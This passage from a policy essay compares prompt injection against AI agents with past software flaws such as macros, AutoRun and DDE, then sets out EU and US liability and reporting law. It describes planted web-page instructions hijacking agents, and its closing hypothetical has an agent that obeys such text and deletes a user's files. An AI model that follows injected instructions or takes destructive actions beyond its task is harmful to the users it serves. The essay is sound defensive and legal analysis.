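Vendors also defended against memory-safety bugs as a class. Data Execution Prevention, which Microsoft's criteria list as a defence-in-depth feature, stops an attacker from running code in memory meant for data. Sandboxes limit what an attacker can reach after taking over a program. Languages such as Java and Rust prevent most of these bugs by checking how a program uses memory. Google reported that memory-safety bugs fell from about three quarters of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to about a quarter in 2024, as it wrote more of the system's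 new code in such languages.

Conventional software even has defences that rely on chance. Address Space Layout Randomization places parts of a program at unpredictable locations, so an attacker doesn't know where to find the code they need. With 256 equally likely locations (an invented number), a blind guess would succeed about 0.4% of the time. Anthropic reported a similar average success rate, 0.54%, for attacks on Claude Opus 5's computer use.

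The two percentages represent different levels of protection. A wrong guess about memory usually crashes the program, which interrupts the attack and may alert someone. A failed injection often has no consequences for the attacker, who can leave the same web page up for the next agent.

A patch for a memory-safety bug is more final than retraining a model. Once a program checks the length of a name before storing it, a 200-character name can't overflow the space reserved for it, whatever the name contains. Retraining a model to resist an injection doesn't guarantee that it will resist a reworded version. The history of memory safety therefore supports fixing the faults around a model one by one, but it gives less reason to expect the same cumulative progress from patching the model's behaviour.

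### Where agents resemble macros, AutoRun and DDE

A macro in a document, an AutoRun worm on a USB stick and an injection in the text of a page all let a stranger run a program with the user's permissions. In each case, the vendor can truthfully say that every component worked as designed.

Microsoft also relied on users to refuse permission, and learned over many years that they often didn't. In 2017 it pointed out that the victim of a DDE attack had to click through prompts, much as Anthropic told LayerX that a victim must have let the connectors run without asking. The attacks did depend on those conditions, but that doesn't show that users will refuse. Microsoft eventually stopped relying on a warning for macros and removed the button that enabled them. Anthropic has moved in that direction with Claude Code by replacing many user approvals with automated review.

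Protections that were on by default had more effect than optional ones, which protected only the few users who looked for them. Microsoft offered the AutoRun restriction as a download for more than 17 months before sending it to everyone, and administrators could block internet macros before Microsoft blocked them by default.

The three histories also suggest that a vendor's decision to call something a feature can be provisional. Microsoft restricted the features because of how much they were abused, although they worked much as they always had. A vendor that waits for abuse on that scale leaves its users exposed to the early attacks. But three cases can't establish a rule, especially since all of them involve one company and ended in a restriction. Windows and Office still contain many features that can run code, and nobody is campaigning to remove most of them.

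### Where the comparison breaks down

Microsoft could restrict its features by checking whether a document contained a macro, whether a file had the Mark of the Web or whether a drive was a USB stick. Software has no comparably simple test for whether a sentence on a web page is an attack.

The older attacks were also more predictable than prompt injection. If a user enables a malicious macro, Office runs it, so Microsoft could open a test file to confirm that its block worked. An agent follows an injection only some of the time, so its vendor can't honestly say that an update fixes all known variants, as Shostack's standard for security updates required.

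The products differ most in their purpose. Word can display a document without running its macros, and most people lose little when the macros don't run, but a computer-use agent's main purpose is to read strangers' text and act on it.

This difference matters less for RCE than for other kinds of harm. Microsoft restricted the step from reading a file to running a program, but still let people read documents and open files on USB sticks. Similarly, an agent searching for a flight has to read unfamiliar pages but seldom needs to install software from them. A vendor could block programs downloaded during such a task by default and require the user to unblock them in a place the agent can't control, as Office does with macros. That rule would have stopped Rehberger's October 2024 attack.

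Coding agents are harder to restrict in this way because installing packages and running code are much of their work. An agent with a command line can also read an attacker's program on a page and type it into a new file, which would carry no label saying it came from the internet. To guard against that, the vendor would have to track where the agent got each command or run everything the agent writes in a sandbox.

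AI vendors can change models and classifiers on their own servers, whereas Microsoft had to get its 2009 AutoRun update onto millions of separate machines. That advantage doesn't extend to permissions and sandboxes in software on the customer's computer, where the restrictions on running programs would have to go.

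## What the law says about disclaimers and unfinished software

Under two European Union laws from 2024, AI vendors gain little protection by calling a product "beta" or telling users that they use it at their own risk. The *Cyber Resilience Act* sets security duties for makers of software and connected devices, and the *Directive on liability for defective products* lets consumers claim compensation for some of the damage that defective software causes. American consumers have no equivalent protection, and how much they can recover often depends on the vendor's contract terms.

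### A definition that ignores the vendor's threat model

Security teams usually ask whether an attack broke a promise the vendor made, but the European Union defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A weakness still meets this definition if the vendor leaves it out of its threat model. Prompt injection fits the definition well because an agent's tendency to obey planted text is a susceptibility that strangers can use to do harm.

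A vendor could object that agents are meant to act on what they read, much as Microsoft said that DDE was a feature. That argument is weaker because the definition covers "weakness" and "susceptibility" as well as flaws, and those words would add little if the product had to malfunction to meet the definition.

The Act defines an "exploitable" vulnerability more narrowly, as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. Unlike OpenAI's bounty, the Act sets no minimum success rate, although a vendor could argue that a very unreliable attack isn't effective. The definition matters because, under the European Union's *Annexes to the Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

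Read literally, this would ban every computer-use agent, since vendors know they can't always stop attackers from hijacking their agents. Legislators probably didn't intend that. The wording allows a narrower reading, because the requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers must not judge risks by their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. Some risk may remain, but manufacturers must reduce it enough to meet the Act's requirements. If they can't, they may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. A vendor therefore couldn't justify leaving a risk unaddressed just by showing that a safer agent would be less useful or more expensive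 to run.

The most workable reading is probably that a model's general tendency to follow injections is a risk to contain, while each known route from an injection to serious harm is a vulnerability to fix before sale. Disguised links that lead an agent out of its project folder would be one such route. On this reading, Anthropic's answer to Wiz, that the attack falls outside its threat model, wouldn't be enough. Regulators and courts may read the requirement more leniently or more strictly.

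Vendors also can't rely entirely on their instructions to users. Their risk assessment has to cover "reasonably foreseeable use", which depends on how people are likely to behave, not only on what the manual says. Anthropic has published figures showing that users approve nearly all permission prompts, so it would have trouble arguing that it couldn't foresee a careless click on "Trust".

### Installed agents and hosted agents

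The Act covers software that the vendor supplies for users to run themselves. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* quotes the Commission's view that software that users only access remotely is not a covered product "on that basis alone". OpenAI's Operator, whose browser ran on OpenAI's servers, would probably have been outside the Act. A different directive sets security duties for larger cloud service providers, but those duties concern how they manage their own systems.

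The Act covers Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Atlas browser because users install them. It also covers any remote processing that the manufacturer developed, or had developed for it, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The Claude model, which reads any planted text, therefore counts as part of Claude Desktop even though it runs on Anthropic's servers.

The law is less clear when a small company sells a desktop agent but rents the model from Anthropic. EU rules exclude cloud services that someone else designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, which seems to describe the rented model. The small company would then be responsible for an app but unable to retrain the part most vulnerable to prompt injection. It could still meet much of its duty by isolating the agent and limiting its permissions.

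A vendor that hosts the whole agent can make users safer, but hosting can also take the product outside the Act. Offering an app to control the agent may bring it back in. In one of the Act's examples, a mobile app needs a service that its manufacturer developed, and the Act covers both the app and the service.

### Why a beta label isn't enough

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed since its adoption, but The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* reports that in September 2026, the Commission still gave that date.

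Article 4(3) then makes an exception for unfinished software that doesn't comply. A vendor may supply it if:

- it is available only for the limited period that testing requires
- a visible sign states clearly that it doesn't comply with the Act
- the sign also states that it will not be available for any purpose other than testing

A "beta" label on a desktop agent sold to the public by subscription indicates that the product may change, but not that it fails to meet the Act's security requirements. A vendor that advertises the agent for everyday work can hardly claim to be supplying it only for testing, and an open-ended beta has no obvious testing period. Anthropic's computer-use tool still had its beta label on three platforms after two years, though the tool is probably outside the Act when sold as a remote service.

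Even for a genuine test version, a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act) tells manufacturers to assess the risks before release, meet the security requirements as far as possible, and handle vulnerabilities. A vendor whose beta product complies doesn't need the exception.

The main duties won't apply at first to many agents now on sale. A product that reached the market before December 2027 becomes subject to them only if the vendor substantially modifies it afterwards, for example with an update that adds features and increases the security risk in a way the vendor hadn't foreseen. Even then, Orrick notes, the vendor doesn't have to make the whole product comply. AI vendors change their agents so often that the exemption may not protect them for long.

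The Act will also require vendors to have a policy for handling and fixing vulnerabilities that outsiders report, and generally to support a product for at least five years. After releasing a security update, they must normally publish a description of what it fixed and how severe the flaw was. Vendors can still decide which reports earn a bounty. But a vendor that fixed a covered product without publishing anything about the flaw, as Anthropic, Google and GitHub did after Guan's reports, would have to explain why.

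### Reporting real attacks

Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an "actively exploited" vulnerability must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. The manufacturer must tell affected users about the problem and anything they can do to protect themselves, which would give them some of the information they lack when a flaw has no CVE.

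Most of the attacks researchers have published wouldn't trigger this duty, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the vulnerability on somebody's system without the owner's permission. A researcher who hijacks an agent on their own machine doesn't provide that evidence. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a previously unknown flaw doesn't have to be reported unless there is evidence of malicious use.

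Vendors must separately report severe incidents, which include those that could lead to an attacker's code running on a user's system. The malicious file that Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder is a borderline case, because Forever's software blocked the installation. The incident resembles what the Act calls a "near miss", which anyone may report voluntarily. If the installation had succeeded and the agent's maker had learned of it after 11 September, the case for mandatory reporting would have been strong.

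Breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The fines give vendors a reason to take the definition of a vulnerability seriously, but they don't compensate users who lose files.

### Liability for defective software in Europe

The new liability directive covers software however the vendor supplies it, including as a cloud service, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. Hosted agents are therefore products under the directive even when they fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

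A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. If a product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, courts must presume that it was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply, a claimant may be able to use a breach of them to establish this presumption.

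Vendors can't use a contract to avoid this liability to the injured person. Google's terms make users "solely responsible" for what Antigravity does, but that clause couldn't defeat a valid claim under the directive. Warnings can affect what people are entitled to expect from a product, but according to one of the directive's recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The directive has a "state-of-the-art" defence, but it probably won't help vendors with prompt injection. A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence doesn't cover a known defect that nobody could fix. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and vendors warn of it in their documentation. A vendor might still argue that nobody could have foreseen the new wording of a particular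 attack. The claimant could answer that the defect was the agent's unrestricted access to the computer, which was dangerous whatever the wording.

A vendor has a better argument that its agent isn't "defective", because people may not be entitled to expect perfect resistance to injections if no company can provide it. This argument, like the claim that prompt injection can't be fixed, is stronger when the agent misuses access that its task required than when it runs a program the task didn't need.

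Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company whose agent wipes its servers can't. The damage must be death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data. Theft of money and loss of privacy don't qualify by themselves, although they are among the most likely results of a hijack.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, although Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones. National parliaments must also pass the directive into national law. In June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new rules take effect on 9 December. If a country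 misses the deadline, consumers there normally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

Britain may follow. Legal 500 reports that in October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish a final report late that year.

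### Contract terms and lawsuits in the United States

American software companies commonly supply their products "as is". Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, those words usually remove the implied promises that a product is of ordinary quality and fit for its purpose. Courts have often applied the same rules to software. A few states, including Massachusetts, restrict such disclaimers in consumer sales.

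Companies also cap what they will pay. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Courts can refuse to enforce a cap that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, and they are most suspicious of caps on compensation for physical injury. Many consumer contracts also require private arbitration and rule out class actions, which matters when each customer's loss is too small to justify a separate case.

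Users who sue over a defective product instead of a broken contract face other difficulties. US product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have disagreed about whether it covers software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. When the only loss is financial, however, many states apply the "economic loss rule", which generally limits people to claims under their contract. A case over deleted files can therefore depend on whether the court treats them as damaged property or as a financial loss.

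In many states, a claimant alleging a design defect must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A sandbox may well count as such a design when a hijack leads to code execution. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US product-liability law, says a warning does not replace a reasonably safe design, much as the European directive does. But US law, unlike the directive, may let a vendor rely on its contract before a court reaches the question of design.

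The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a lawsuit from a consumer. It may treat a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In 2017 it sued D-Link over poorly secured routers and cameras. A judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC hadn't identified actual harm to consumers, but the rest of the case continued, and D-Link agreed in 2019 to set up a software security programme. If an agent had destroyed people's files, the FTC would have actual harm to cite. The vendor could still argue that users might have avoided it, which would depend on how much control they had.

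Legislators have begun to write laws specifically for AI products. California passed a law in 2025 that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over defective designs.

### A claim for destroyed files

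Suppose a woman in Germany subscribes in January 2027 to a new desktop agent labelled "beta". During setup she accepts a warning about prompt injection and terms that make her responsible for the agent's actions. She asks it to compare flights. A page it opens contains planted instructions, and the agent runs a command that deletes her family photos and personal documents. She has no backup and pays a firm €1,500 to recover some of the files.

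She can claim under the German law implementing the directive if the agent first reached the market after 9 December 2026. The terms don't block her claim, and the vendor can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker who exploited the defect. She mainly has to prove the defect. Her best argument is that people are entitled to expect a flight search not to delete their files, and that ordinary containment would have prevented the deletion. If the vendor holds the session logs, she can ask the court to order their disclosure, and the court can presume a defect if the vendor refuses to comply.

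Her conduct could reduce the award. The vendor would have a reasonable argument for this if she had switched off a sandbox that was on by default, but a weaker one if she had only clicked through a warning that every user must accept. She can recover the €1,500 if it was a reasonable expense. Whether she receives anything for the sentimental value of the lost photos depends on German law, because the directive leaves compensation for non-material loss to each country.

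Small changes to the facts would alter her claim:

| What the hijacked agent does | Covered by the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes her personal files | Yes, if the agent was defective | Destroyed personal data counts as damage |
| Deletes files she can restore free from a backup | Probably not | She has suffered no material loss |
| Deletes a client's files that she uses for work | No | Data used for professional purposes is excluded |
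| Publishes her private photos | Not by itself | Loss of privacy is outside the directive, though data-protection law may help |
| Sends €1,500 from her bank account | No | The loss is purely financial |

The third row matters for people who use one laptop for work and home. The directive excludes other property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes, but its exclusion for data used for professional purposes omits the word "exclusively". A freelancer could therefore recover compensation for a damaged laptop that she also uses at home, but might not for a file that she uses for both. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, describes the data exclusion more narrowly, as covering only data used exclusively for professional purposes.

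Now suppose the same thing happens to a woman in Ohio whose contract has a cap like the one in OpenAI's 2024 terms. She has paid $20 a month for three months, so the cap is $100, and her recovery bill is $1,500. The "as is" clause may prevent her from recovering even $100 for breach of an implied warranty. To avoid the cap, she would have to persuade a court or arbitrator that it was unconscionable or didn't apply to her claim. She would then face disputes over whether software is a product and whether data is property. A lawyer would probably charge more than $1,500 to argue these points. If the vendor had advertised the agent as safe to use on personal files, she might do better under a state law against deceptive practices. Some of these laws let successful consumers recover their legal fees.
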